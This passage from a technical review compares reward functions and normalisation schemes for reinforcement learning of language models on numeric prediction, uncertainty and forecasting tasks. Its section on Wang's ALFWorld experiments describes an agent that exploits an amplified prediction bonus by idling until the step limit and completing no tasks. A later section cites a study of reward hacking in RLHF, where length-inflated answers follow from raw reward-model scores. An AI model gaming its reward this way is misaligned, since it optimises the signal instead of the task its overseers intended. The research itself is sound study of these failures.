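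REAL's advantage over exact match appeared on unfamiliar material. On the benchmark most like the training data, exact match was slightly ahead, 93.7 to 93.2. On MT Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, REAL led 59.3 to 52.9. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, exact match again led on the familiar benchmark, 94.0 to 92.0, but REAL led on average, 67.0 to 63.2. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 62.6 to 71.0 with REAL, but Zhang and colleagues did not train an exact-match version at that size.

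A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate scores, since a model that always scores one point too high can still have a perfect correlation. REAL reduced the Mistral model's MAE to 0.70 points, from 0.81 with supervised fine-tuning, but the paper gives no MAE for the exact-match version. The evaluation may also favour REAL because it takes each model's probability-weighted average as its final score. REAL's reward uses this average, while the exact-match reward does not.

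### How steeply the reward falls

Li and colleagues tested how quickly a reward should shrink as error grows, using visual-measurement tasks in which every answer earns some credit. A typical task is to estimate the height of an image, taking the radius of a red circle as 1 unit. They compared their exponential reward with one that decreases linearly with relative error. In both cases, they used GRPO after the same supervised training.

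With the exponential reward, 64.7 per cent of estimates were within 10 per cent of the true value, compared with 60.0 per cent with the linear reward. Normalising by the standard deviation removes the effect of a reward's scale but not of its curvature, for example in a group with relative errors of 5, 10, 50 and 60 per cent.

| Relative error | Advantage, linear reward | Advantage, exponential reward (α = 3) |
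|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 50% | −0.78 | −0.89 |
| 60% | −1.19 | −1.08 |

The exponential reward nearly doubles the reward gap between the two good estimates and halves the gap between the two bad ones. This should help a fairly accurate model become precise, but be less useful for a model that makes mostly large errors.

The measured benefit is modest, though. The test has 300 questions, so the difference is 14 answers, and Li and colleagues report only one result for each reward. The benefit also depends on the steepness of the exponential form, which did worse than the straight line with $\alpha = 1$ or $\alpha = 5$. A developer who adopts the exponential form without tuning it could easily lose accuracy.

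Other parts of the training mattered at least as much. Training on targets below 1 before larger ones added 6.7 percentage points. The supervised preparation, which taught the model to measure a length by laying a reference segment along it step by step, mattered even more. When ordinary written explanations replaced it, the model reached only 37.7 per cent after reinforcement learning.

### Squared error on a transformed target

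Another way to limit the effect of extreme values is to transform the target before computing the error. Chen and colleagues do this in GenRe², which first trains a network to write out a number digit by digit, then trains it further with negative squared error as the reward. They tested it on 100 tabular datasets with small networks that are not language models. In these tests, they only subtracted the mean of the training targets and divided by their standard deviation, which leaves the relative sizes of errors unchanged.

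The final prediction was the mean or median of 128 sampled answers. Without reinforcement learning, the average root mean squared error was 0.533 for the mean and 0.548 for the median. The better of two versions of GenRe² reduced these to 0.515 and 0.519. The best result from supervised methods that account for the distance between digits was 0.531. These averages varied by only about 0.001 or 0.002 across five random seeds, so the improvement is small but probably real.

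The gap between the mean and median also shrank from 0.016 to 0.004, as expected when training reduces the spread among answers. Reinforcement learning is a disadvantage, however, when someone could pick out the best of many samples. Chen and colleagues compared the models on the sample closest to the truth. GenRe² was ahead with one sample per question, but the network from before reinforcement learning overtook it as the number of samples grew.

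A few huge values would have dominated the squared error in predictions of code's memory use and running time, so Chen and colleagues replaced each value with its position on a standard bell curve. The median becomes 0, a value larger than 84 per cent of the training data becomes 1, and a value larger than 99.9 per cent becomes about 3.1, however large it is in the original units. They also stopped the reward from falling below −50, but only an error of about 7 or more on this scale would reach that limit.

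The table compares a pretrained code model before further training, after additional supervised training, and after GenRe². An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the average.

| Training | Memory: rank correlation | Memory: R² | Running time: rank correlation | Running time: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.935 | 0.009 | 0.536 | −0.003 |
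| More supervised training | 0.913 | −0.002 | 0.555 | −224.8 |
| GenRe² | 0.967 | 0.083 | 0.598 | −0.001 |

GenRe² ranked the programs better, but its R² stayed close to zero. For memory use, the rank correlation was 0.967, so the low R² suggests that the model still badly missed a few extreme values. This is consistent with the transformed reward, which gives an extreme value little more weight than a large one. The training would therefore help a developer find out which of two programs needs more memory much more than it would help someone buy enough memory for the largest program.

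Chen and colleagues compare GenRe² with supervised training but not with reinforcement learning on a different reward, so the gain could come as much from reinforcement learning in general as from the transformed squared error. A run with the same algorithm and an untransformed target would show how much the transformation contributes. Chen and colleagues also trained only one model per method on the code tasks.

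## Experiments that change only the normalisation

An agent that earns a reward only at the end of a long task learns slowly, so researchers sometimes add a small reward at every step. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested one such bonus in 74 training runs, registering predictions before the runs finished. The main experiments used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a household task. Success earned 10 points and failure 0.

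At each step, the agent also had to predict what it would observe next, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The bonus was 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step. Over an episode, these changes add up to the last score minus the first, so the total bonus could never exceed 0.1, which is small next to a reward of 10. Yet with standard GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter model ended training with a success rate of 1.0 per cent when it received the bonus and 49.5 per cent when it did not.

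### How a bonus of 0.1 came to dominate

If one of four attempts succeeds, the standard deviation of the task rewards is 4.33, so a bonus of 0.1 changes an advantage by only about 0.02. If all four fail, their task rewards are equal, and the total rewards differ only because of the bonus and a 0.1 penalty for invalid actions. Standard-deviation normalisation then scales up these small differences, producing advantages as large as those from differences in task reward.

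Wang's software treated each step as a separate sample and normalised over all the steps in a group, up to 200. The largest possible advantage is 1.73 in a group of four values, but about 14 in a group of 200. Suppose the prediction score rises from 0 to 1 at two steps, falls from 1 to 0 at two others and stays the same at the remaining 196. The standard deviation of the bonuses is then 0.014, and each bonus of 0.1 becomes an advantage of about 7. GRPO cancels the coefficient, so the advantage is still about 7 if the coefficient is lowered from 0.1 to 0.01.

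The experiments matched this calculation. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the advantages reached about 7 to 9, with no trend across the coefficients, and success ended at 1, 0 and 1 per cent. As the agent became more predictable, it succeeded less often, so there were more groups of failures where the bonus dominated. By the end, the agent always predicted correctly, ran every episode to the 50-step limit and completed no tasks. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

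| Training | Success late in training | Success in a final test of 140 games |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no bonus | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Standard GRPO with bonus | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| The same, ignoring groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Mean-only normalisation with bonus | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| Mean-only normalisation, no bonus | 52.6% | 57.9% |

Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the baseline level. The bonus then did no harm, but the model did at least as well without it. Most rows in the table show a single run, and three baseline runs ranged from 39.1 to 51.6 per cent late in training, so the smaller differences could be chance. The collapse is far too large to be chance, and it also occurred in a second run, in models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and with groups of 8 and 16 attempts. Switching to mean-only normalisation after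 the collapse did not restore the agent's performance.

This can happen even in groups that aren't all failures. In WebShop, a simulated online shop that gives partial credit, the bonus cut the success rate from 60.4 to 1.0 per cent, and mean-only normalisation brought it back to 59.4 per cent.

### Why fixed labels are less dangerous

Unlike a model that predicts a review's rating, Wang's agent could affect what it had to predict. It chose its own actions, so it could make its next observation easier to predict by staying where little happened. In a control run, Wang replaced the bonus with random values that varied as much but that the agent couldn't influence. Success fell to 23.4 per cent, about 26 points below the baseline, but not to zero. Amplified noise was harmful in itself, but an agent that could exploit the amplified signal did much worse.

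With fixed labels, the complete collapse is less likely, but amplification can still cause problems if the reward has a second component. Suppose four rollouts all answer 4 to a review with a true rating of 5. With an error-based reward alone, their advantages are zero. If one of them earns an extra 0.01 for tidy formatting, its advantage becomes 1.73, the same as a correct answer would get against three wrong ones under exact match. Reducing the formatting bonus to 0.001 would make almost no difference.

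### Bounded rewards under PPO

The same prediction bonus didn't cause a collapse under PPO or under a method that normalises over the whole batch, neither of which divides by the spread within a group. Success was 37.5 per cent under PPO and 48.4 per cent under the batch method, compared with 55.2 per cent without the bonus. PPO is sensitive to reward scale in a different way, because very large rewards make its second network, the critic, harder to train.

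Fu, Zhao and colleagues compared several ways of rescaling rewards under PPO in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). They trained a model with 2 billion parameters using a reward model's scores. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with those from before reinforcement learning, with an adjustment for length. A win rate of 50 per cent means no change.

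| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length of answers |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Score limited to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Score rescaled to 0–1 by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid of the score's lead over a reference answer | 70.8% | 1,207 |

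The best method is the one Fu and colleagues propose. They subtract a reference answer's score $r_{\text{ref}}$ and apply a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

$$r' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

An answer that scores 2 points above the reference earns 0.88, and one that scores 5 points above it earns 0.99, so very high scores bring little extra reward. Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off.

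Rescaling by the minimum and maximum, the method most similar to dividing an error by its largest value, did almost as well. Limiting the score to within one standard deviation of its mean also sets bounds, but the model trained this way lost every comparison. This may be because the bounds rose with the average score, since a fixed ceiling on the raw score did help in a separate test. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also helped. Rescaling to 0–1 can shrink the reward relative to the KL penalty, so some of its benefit may come from a stronger penalty rather than from the bounds.

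These results carry over only partly to error-based rewards. The sigmoid helped less under GRPO, which has no critic, and Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that a more stable critic accounts for much of the benefit. They also want the reward to level off because a reward model's highest scores are its least reliable. An error computed from a correct label is as reliable near zero as anywhere else, so flattening the reward near its maximum would mostly hide useful differences between small errors.

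### Another estimate of the maximum

Dividing by the largest possible value is simple on a scale from 1 to 5, but for some tasks the maximum takes a lot of computation to find. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model to write programs for a selection problem. Each item has a value, some pairs gain or lose value when chosen together, and strict rules limit which items can be combined. The main reward for a selection that obeyed the rules was its total value divided by an estimate of the highest attainable value. A selection that broke a rule earned 0 for this part of the reward.

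The estimate sums the largest item values, as many as a program may select, and adds the average positive pair value multiplied by the number of pairs that could contribute. In an ablation, Massoudi and colleagues replaced the second term with the sum of the largest pair values. For example, suppose a program may choose three items, which form three pairs. The three best items are worth 6 in total, and the positive pair values are 18, 12, 9, 3, 2 and 1, with an average of 7.5. The original estimate is 6 + 3 × 7.5 = 28.5, and the alternative is 6 + (18 + 12 + 9) = 45. A valid selection worth 27 would earn 27/28.5 ≈ 0.95 with the original estimate and 27/45 = 0.60 with the alternative.

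With the original estimate as the denominator, the trained models' programs produced valid selections on an average of 97.83 per cent of test problems, and the three runs hardly differed. With the alternative denominator, the average was 70.40 per cent, with two runs at 57.5 and 55.2 per cent and the third at 98.5 per cent. Most of the failures were rule violations. The alternative denominator seems to have made training unreliable, though three runs are too few to show how often training would fail.

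All 64 rollouts in a group share the same denominator, so GRPO would cancel it if this were the only reward. But Massoudi and colleagues give this reward a weight of 0.7 and add smaller rewards for correct formatting and for code that runs. Those don't change with the denominator, so a larger denominator makes the quality of the selection count for relatively less. The reward is also capped at 1, which affects selections worth more than the original estimate but has no effect with the alternative, because no selection can exceed it. Either difference could have destabilised training, and the ablation doesn't separate them. It does show that a guaranteed upper bound can be a worse denominator than an estimate that some selections exceed.

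### When a constant shift matters

Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. But in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a case where such a shift made training fail. They trained small Llama and Qwen models on a single mathematics problem. When right answers earned 1 and wrong answers 0, Llama's accuracy on one such problem rose from about 10 to 100 per cent in around 200 rounds. When right answers earned 0 and wrong answers −1, rewards stayed close to −1 and accuracy on other problems mostly declined.

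The shift didn't cancel because Hu and colleagues used no baseline. They sampled one rollout per round and used its reward directly as the multiplier in the update. In theory the shift should still be harmless on average, but each update used only one answer.

With rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model is updated only after right answers, which become more likely, whereas rewards of 0 and −1 update it only after wrong answers, which become less likely. The probability a wrong answer loses spreads over all other possible answers, nearly all of which are also wrong. A model that is right 10 per cent of the time would get this second kind of update after nine in ten answers, and none would directly reinforce the right answer. The two versions should agree over enough small steps, but a few hundred noisy steps were apparently too few. Hu and colleagues did not test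 this explanation.

The "1 minus" in the rescaled reward therefore matters when training has no baseline. If the true rating is 5, an answer of 4 gets a reward of 0.75 with the "1 minus" and −0.25 without it, so training reinforces the answer in the first case and discourages it in the second.

### Scores bunched near 1

Dividing an error by a very large maximum can push most rewards close to 1. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* when training a model to answer questions about images. For tasks such as reading text in a picture, they score an answer by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to correct it. Answers with one mistake and with ten can both score above 0.9. In a 200-character passage, for example, they would score 0.995 and 0.95.

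GRPO would spread these scores out if they were the whole reward. Yu and colleagues add up several criteria, however, and a gap of 0.045 on one criterion hardly counts next to another that is either 0 or 1. They therefore stretch each criterion's scores within the group before adding them:

$$\tilde{s} = \ell + (u - \ell)\,\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Here $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the group's lowest and highest scores on that criterion. The limits $\ell$ and $u$ depend on a threshold for acceptable work. The stretched scores run from 0 to 1 if the group has scores on both sides of the threshold, from 0.5 to 1 if all its scores are above it, and from 0 to 0.5 if all are below it. Without this safeguard, the best of several failed answers would get a score of 1. In a group entirely above the threshold, scores of 0.995, 0.98 and 0.95 become 1, 0.83 and 0.5.

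The stretching makes small and large gaps the same size. Scores of 0.995 and 0.990 would also become 1 and 0.5, even if the difference came from an error in the reference text. The next step can make this worse, because it gives no reward to an answer whose stretched scores are below full marks on two or more essential criteria. An almost perfect answer can get a reward of 0 because other rollouts were slightly better on two of these criteria.

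The complete method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks by 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points on three training sets, compared with ordinary training on checkable answers. The method also changes how the training program checks answers and combines criteria, so the gains can't be credited to the stretching alone.

### Reinforcing the least bad answer

GRPO can reinforce wrong answers. For example, if a review's true rating is 5 and the group's answers are 4, 4, 2 and 1, it can reinforce the two 4s. In *The Peril of Preference*, Garg and Venkatesh (2025) regard this as a flaw. They trained a model to rate two programs from 0 to 10 by how likely each was to be correct, and rewarded it based on whether the ratings favoured the right one. In an early batch of 512 rollouts, they found that 18 per cent had failed by their standard but still got a positive advantage.

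Their remedy, CoRPO, sets a minimum acceptable reward and uses it as the baseline whenever the group's average is lower:

$$b = \max(r_{\min},\; \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G))$$

If only an exact rating is acceptable, the answers 4, 4, 2 and 1 have advantages of −1, −1, −3 and −4 before any division. Training discourages all four answers, but the 4s least. Once the group's average exceeds the minimum, the baseline is the same as in GRPO. Garg and Venkatesh also tested a simpler version that always uses the minimum. The table combines the two halves of each of their tests and counts an item as solved if any of 16 attempts got it right.

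| Test | GRPO | Fixed minimum | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct program and one incorrect, as in training (196 items) | 86.7% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Both programs correct or both incorrect (98 items) | 69.4% | 78.6% | 75.5% |
| Answers to mathematics problems (157 items) | 80.3% | 83.4% | 81.5% |

GRPO was slightly ahead on the familiar task and behind on the unfamiliar ones. The gap is sizeable only in the middle row, where the fixed minimum beat GRPO by nine items and CoRPO beat it by six. Garg and Venkatesh report no repeated runs.

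Reinforcing the least bad answer, as GRPO does, is a flaw in some tasks but not in others. A program that almost works may be useless, but a model that moves from 1 to 4 when the true rating is 5 has lowered its MAE. For numeric predictions, partial credit is often meant to reinforce the least bad answer. CoRPO also relies heavily on negative updates when a model is weak, which is how Hu and colleagues' training went wrong. Unlike that training, CoRPO still reinforces answers above the minimum whenever they appear.

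A second experiment reduced the reward from ten levels to four, which puts neighbouring levels further apart. CoRPO doesn't divide by the spread of rewards, so a group with similar rewards produces only small updates. Using fewer levels raised the average accuracy of single attempts on the familiar task from 37 to 56 per cent, but the share of items solved in at least one of 16 attempts fell from 85 to 83 per cent. A finer scale carries more information, but the model may learn less from it if the steps are too small.

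### Using only the ranks

A more radical solution ignores the size of the rewards. *GOPO* (2026) ranks the rollouts in a group and spaces their advantages evenly from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst. If $\rho_i$ is the rank of rollout $i$, with 1 for the best, then

$$A_i = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G - 1}$$

| Error | Advantage in standard GRPO | Advantage from ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 2.00 |
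| 2 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.28 | −0.67 |
| 10 | −1.70 | −2.00 |

Changing the last error from 10 to 1,000 doesn't change the ranks, so one absurd answer can't hide the differences among the others. However, an error of 3 now counts as a failure, although it is much closer to the best answer than to the worst.

Ranking the rollouts also removes the effect of the denominator and most of the effect of the curve. Absolute error, squared error and exponential decay put the same rollouts in the same order, so they lead to the same updates. This is a disadvantage when the curve was chosen for a reason. If an event has a true chance of 0.7, the rollout that states the highest probability ranks first 70 per cent of the time and last 30 per cent of the time. With advantages of 2 for first place and −2 for last, its average advantage is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, so training pushes the model towards certainty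 even if the reward is a proper scoring rule.

On a scale from 1 to 5, many rollouts give the same answer, but the formula as it stands would assign them different ranks and therefore different advantages. Giving tied rollouts their average rank would avoid this.

The main argument for ranks, given in *G3PO* (2026), is that reward models learn from comparisons, so they judge which of two answers is better more reliably than they score each one. This doesn't apply to a measured error, where a miss of 10 minutes is twice a miss of 5. *HumorGen* (2026), which trains models to write jokes, objects to ranks even for preference ratings, because they discard information about how strongly people prefer one joke to another. *ODRPO* (2026) keeps some information about the size of differences by splitting a graded reward into pass-or-fail tests, one for each level. It computes an advantage for each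 test and weights it by the distance between levels.

In one of the cleaner comparisons, Niu, He and colleagues (*From Absolute to Relative*, 2026) trained a small model on writing tasks with GRPO, first on an existing reward model's scores and then on ranks derived from those scores and mapped to the range from 0 to 1. Using the ranks raised the overall quality score from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. Replacing the reward model with one trained to rank several answers together raised it to 81.3, so a better reward model helped much more than converting the same scores to ranks.

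On mathematics problems, Niu and colleagues combine ranks with a check for correctness, because ranking a group of correct solutions always puts one of them last. They cap both the penalty for a correct solution and the positive advantage of an incorrect one at 0.001. Numeric predictions can't be divided into correct and incorrect in this way unless someone chooses a tolerance.

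## Experiments on uncertainty and rare values

A model can have a low average error and still give no sign of which predictions are likely to be wrong. It can also keep the average low by almost never predicting a rare value. The Distribution-Aware Reward (DAR) of Park and colleagues is meant to make the spread among a model's sampled answers reflect its uncertainty. It treats the $K$ rollouts in a group as one forecast and scores them with the negative CRPS:

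$$R = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}|p_k - y| + \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{\ell}|p_k - p_\ell|$$

The first term is the group's negative MAE, and the second is half the average distance between pairs, including each rollout paired with itself. Each rollout's reward is the group's score minus the group's score without that rollout.

In the earlier example, with answers of 3, 4 and 8 and a true value of 5, the MAE is 2 and half the average distance is 1.11, so the group scores −0.89. Without the 8, the MAE falls to 1.5, but half the average distance falls to 0.25 and the score drops to −1.25. The 8 therefore receives 0.36, the difference between the two scores.

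| Answer | Advantage, absolute error | Advantage, squared error | DAR reward | Advantage, DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.11 | −1.41 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 8 | −1.22 | −1.31 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

Both pointwise rewards discourage the 8, while DAR reinforces it. The three answers average 5, but without the 8 they would average 3.5. Park and colleagues use the average of 32 samples as the final prediction, so errors on opposite sides of the truth can cancel. When they trained a model to predict the running time of programs for graphics processors, DAR raised the share of groups with answers on both sides of the truth from 37.7 to 53.6 per cent.

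The table compares the final predictions on all five real tasks. Higher rank correlation and lower root mean squared error (RMSE) are better.

| Task | Supervised training | Squared-error reward | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time, rank correlation | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Memory use, rank correlation | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Energy change when a molecule enters water, RMSE | 2.755 | 2.561 | 2.360 |
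| Preference of a molecule for oil over water, RMSE | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.776 |
| Solubility in water, RMSE | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.871 |

DAR did best on every task, though its lead on solubility was tiny. The MAE also fell only slightly on the programming tasks, from 0.012 to 0.011 milliseconds and from 29.8 to 29.1 thousand bytes. The pointwise baseline used squared error, so these results don't show how DAR compares with a rescaled MAE. Training on DAR's first term alone would have shown this, but Park and colleagues report no such run.

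The paper's other variants show that DAR's advantage depends on the task. Adding a variance bonus to the squared-error reward cut the error on the energy task to 2.388, most of the way to DAR's result, but left the correlation for running time at 0.59. Group size also mattered, as DAR's own correlation for running time was only 0.59 with four rollouts instead of 12.

The CRPS and squared error favour the same answer once a model can work out the true value, so theory doesn't explain why the predictions became more accurate. Park and colleagues argue that DAR helps by giving the model a better signal before it reaches that point. The rise in groups with predictions on both sides of the true value is consistent with their argument.

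### What happens to the spread

A 90 per cent prediction interval should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. Across the five tasks, the coverage of Park and colleagues' intervals differed from 90 per cent by an average of 15 percentage points after supervised training, 42 after training on squared error and 3 after training with DAR. The intervals from squared-error training contained the true value only about half the time, even though the interval widths had been corrected for all three methods.

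Training with the squared-error reward removed most of the spread among samples. For memory use, the standard deviation was 2,070 bytes after supervised training, 303 with DAR and 0.002 with the squared-error reward. This agrees with the proof that pointwise rewards do not reward spread. The proof also covers absolute error, so a rescaled MAE would probably narrow the spread too.

The agreement is weaker for DAR itself. On running time, the model trained with DAR had a worse CRPS (0.339) than the supervised model (0.307), although DAR is computed from the CRPS. Park and colleagues attribute this to a few difficult programs for which the DAR model's predictions were too narrow. The DAR model does better when the worst 2 per cent of programs are left out, but a warning would have been most useful for those programs.

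Two details of the training weaken the guarantee that honest uncertainty scores best. The formula understates the spread by a factor of $(K-1)/K$, which makes it about 8 per cent too low with 12 rollouts. Park and colleagues also kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can change the best answer under a proper scoring rule. That division let them use the same KL coefficient on all five tasks, even though the tasks have different units.

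### Why average error favours common values

Suppose nine in ten films in the training data have a rating of 60 out of 100 and one in ten has a rating of 20. A model sees a poster in a style that is three times as common among the badly rated films as among the others. The chance that this film has a rating of 20 is then 3/(3 + 9), or 25 per cent, so the median is still 60. Under absolute error, the model should answer 20 only if the poster's style is more than nine times as common among the badly rated films.

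Answering 60 is correct for posters drawn from the same mix as the training data, but it becomes a problem when rare cases matter out of proportion to their number, as they often do in medicine. *Injecting Distributional Awareness into MLLMs via Reinforcement Learning for Deep Imbalanced Regression* (Du, Song and Li, 2026) therefore trains models on unbalanced data and tests them on roughly balanced data. The models predicted people's ages, film ratings or the maturity of a child's bones from images.

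Their method, CCC-GRPO, rewards agreement across a whole batch of images. To score one rollout, it puts that rollout's prediction in a list with the model's average predictions for the other images in the batch. It then compares the list $q$ with the true values $y$ using the concordance correlation coefficient:

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(q, y)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(y) + (\mu_q - \mu_y)^2}$$

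The covariance is large when predictions rise and fall with the true values. A model that gives the same answer for every image has a covariance of zero and receives no reward, no matter how close that answer is to the average.

The denominator equals the mean squared error plus twice the covariance, so the reward is highest when the squared error is small relative to the covariance. This rewards the model for moving its predictions away from the middle. Suppose the true ages in a batch are 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the model's average predictions for the first three people are 35, 45 and 55. For the 80-year-old, the reward is highest at an answer of about 83. Because the other predictions contain errors, going slightly past the true age adds more to the covariance than to the squared error. If the other predictions were exact, the best answer would be 80.

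### Gains on rare values

Du and colleagues used GRPO, with four rollouts per image, to compare this reward with one based on absolute error. Because GRPO cancels any divisor that all rollouts in a group share, a rescaled MAE should behave almost the same as their absolute-error reward. The table shows the MAE of a 3-billion-parameter model. Common values had more than 100 training examples each, and rare values had fewer than 20.

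| Task | Common, absolute error | Common, CCC | Rare, absolute error | Rare, CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in the AgeDB photos (years) | 5.48 | 5.42 | 7.58 | 6.40 |
| Age in the IMDB-WIKI photos (years) | 6.60 | 6.26 | 23.06 | 20.17 |
| Film rating from a poster (0–100) | 5.06 | 5.60 | 21.14 | 16.35 |
| Bone age from an X-ray (months) | 14.87 | 14.15 | 17.42 | 14.35 |

The batch reward lowered the error on rare values in all four tasks. For film ratings, it also raised the error on common values, and the same happened with a 7-billion-parameter model (from 4.36 to 4.85). The theory predicts this trade-off, since moving away from the median should increase the average error on data like the training set. Someone who cares only about MAE on ordinary films would do better with the absolute-error reward.

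The other three tasks fit the theory less well, because the error on common values fell too. Rebalancing can't explain that, so the batch reward may also have given the models more to learn from. Du and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and a gain of 0.06 years on AgeDB could easily be due to chance.

Another experiment gave more weight to absolute errors on rare values. This lowered the error on rare ages in AgeDB from 7.58 to 6.75 years, but raised the overall error on bone age from 15.45 to 20.87 months. The experiment left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it would have cancelled the weights. A reward for rank correlation alone did even better than CCC on rare AgeDB ages, with an error of 5.37 years. It did worse on common ages, because predictions can be in the right order and still be too high or too low.

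### Training models to state their confidence

A developer can ask the model how confident it is instead of using the spread among samples. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions from a set of paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary evidence, and to state the probability that its answer was correct. One version earned a reward only for correct answers. Another earned the same reward minus a penalty based on the Brier score of its stated confidence. To calculate calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and measured the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group.

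| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Training on correctness alone gave a Brier score and a calibration error of 0.37 each, exactly what a model would get if it were right 63 per cent of the time and always claimed certainty. Adding the Brier score to the reward almost eliminated the calibration error and hardly changed accuracy, as the theory predicts. On mathematics problems, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

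However, a model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that stated 62 per cent confidence in every answer would also have a calibration error near zero, and its Brier score would be 0.24. The trained model's score of 0.21 is modestly better, so it had learned something about which answers were likely to be right.

Changing the reward reduced calibration error more than changing the instructions. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis, but its error on unfamiliar tasks was still 0.21. A proper scoring rule gives the highest expected reward for honest confidence on the training questions, but it doesn't ensure that the model can judge its own answers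 on other tasks.

The model also has to try suitable confidence values before training can reinforce them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that stated confidences tend to cluster on a few high values. If the true chance is 0.4 and the model only ever states 0.8 or more, its expected Brier score is at least 0.16 worse than if it stated 0.4. If it states something near 0.4 in one rollout out of 100, about 92 per cent of groups of eight rollouts will contain no such value. Training can still favour 0.8 over 0.95, so confidence may come down gradually.

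PPO trains a critic to predict the reward, and *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) uses the critic's output as a confidence estimate for numeric predictions, so the model doesn't have to be asked for one. If the reward is the negated absolute error, the critic predicts the expected error in the original units. The paper also proposes a Gaussian reward, whose fixed bounds make the critic's output easier to interpret. With a rescaled MAE, a critic value of 0.8 would correspond to an expected error of one fifth of the worst attainable error.

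### Forecasting real events

Future events are a harder test, because even a good forecaster stays uncertain about them. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model received news headlines from before a chosen date and output a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score. They trained the model on each question once, in chronological order, because repeating questions would have taught it the outcomes.

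With standard GRPO, 39.3 per cent of the model's forecasts were below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the share was 7.9 per cent. This agrees with the calculation that the division can push a model towards certainty even under a proper scoring rule. Some events are nearly certain, so extreme forecasts can be right, but the model also gave a probability of 1 where its reasoning included doubts.

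Leaving out the division caused some answers to switch between English and Chinese or contain gibberish. Turtel and colleagues penalized such text and added 100,000 automatically generated questions, then tested the models on 1,265 later questions. The table also includes ReMax, a related method that subtracts a baseline without dividing by the spread.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
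|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Always answering 50 per cent would give a Brier score of 0.25. Training improved both accuracy and calibration, but the market still did much better. Turtel and colleagues note that leaving out the division is safer with the Brier score because it is bounded, so no single reward can be extremely large. A rescaled MAE has the same advantage over a raw error.

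### Absolute against squared error for probabilities

Neither Damani and colleagues nor Turtel and colleagues trained a model on the absolute error of its stated probability. Tan and colleagues compared Brier, logarithmic and related scores. No direct comparison with squared error has therefore tested the prediction that absolute error would drive forecasts to 0 or 1.

Tan and colleagues show experimentally that rewards with the same best answer can produce different models. They designed several rewards that make honesty optimal but penalise overconfidence and underconfidence to different degrees. The trained models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty.

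*Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model as a verifier that rates solutions to mathematics and programming problems from 0 (surely wrong) to 10 (surely right). It reports that squared error "often pushes predictions to the extremes", although it shows no comparison. This seems to contradict the theory, since squared error alone favours honest ratings. But the verifier was trained with GRPO, whose division by the standard deviation could have caused the problem.

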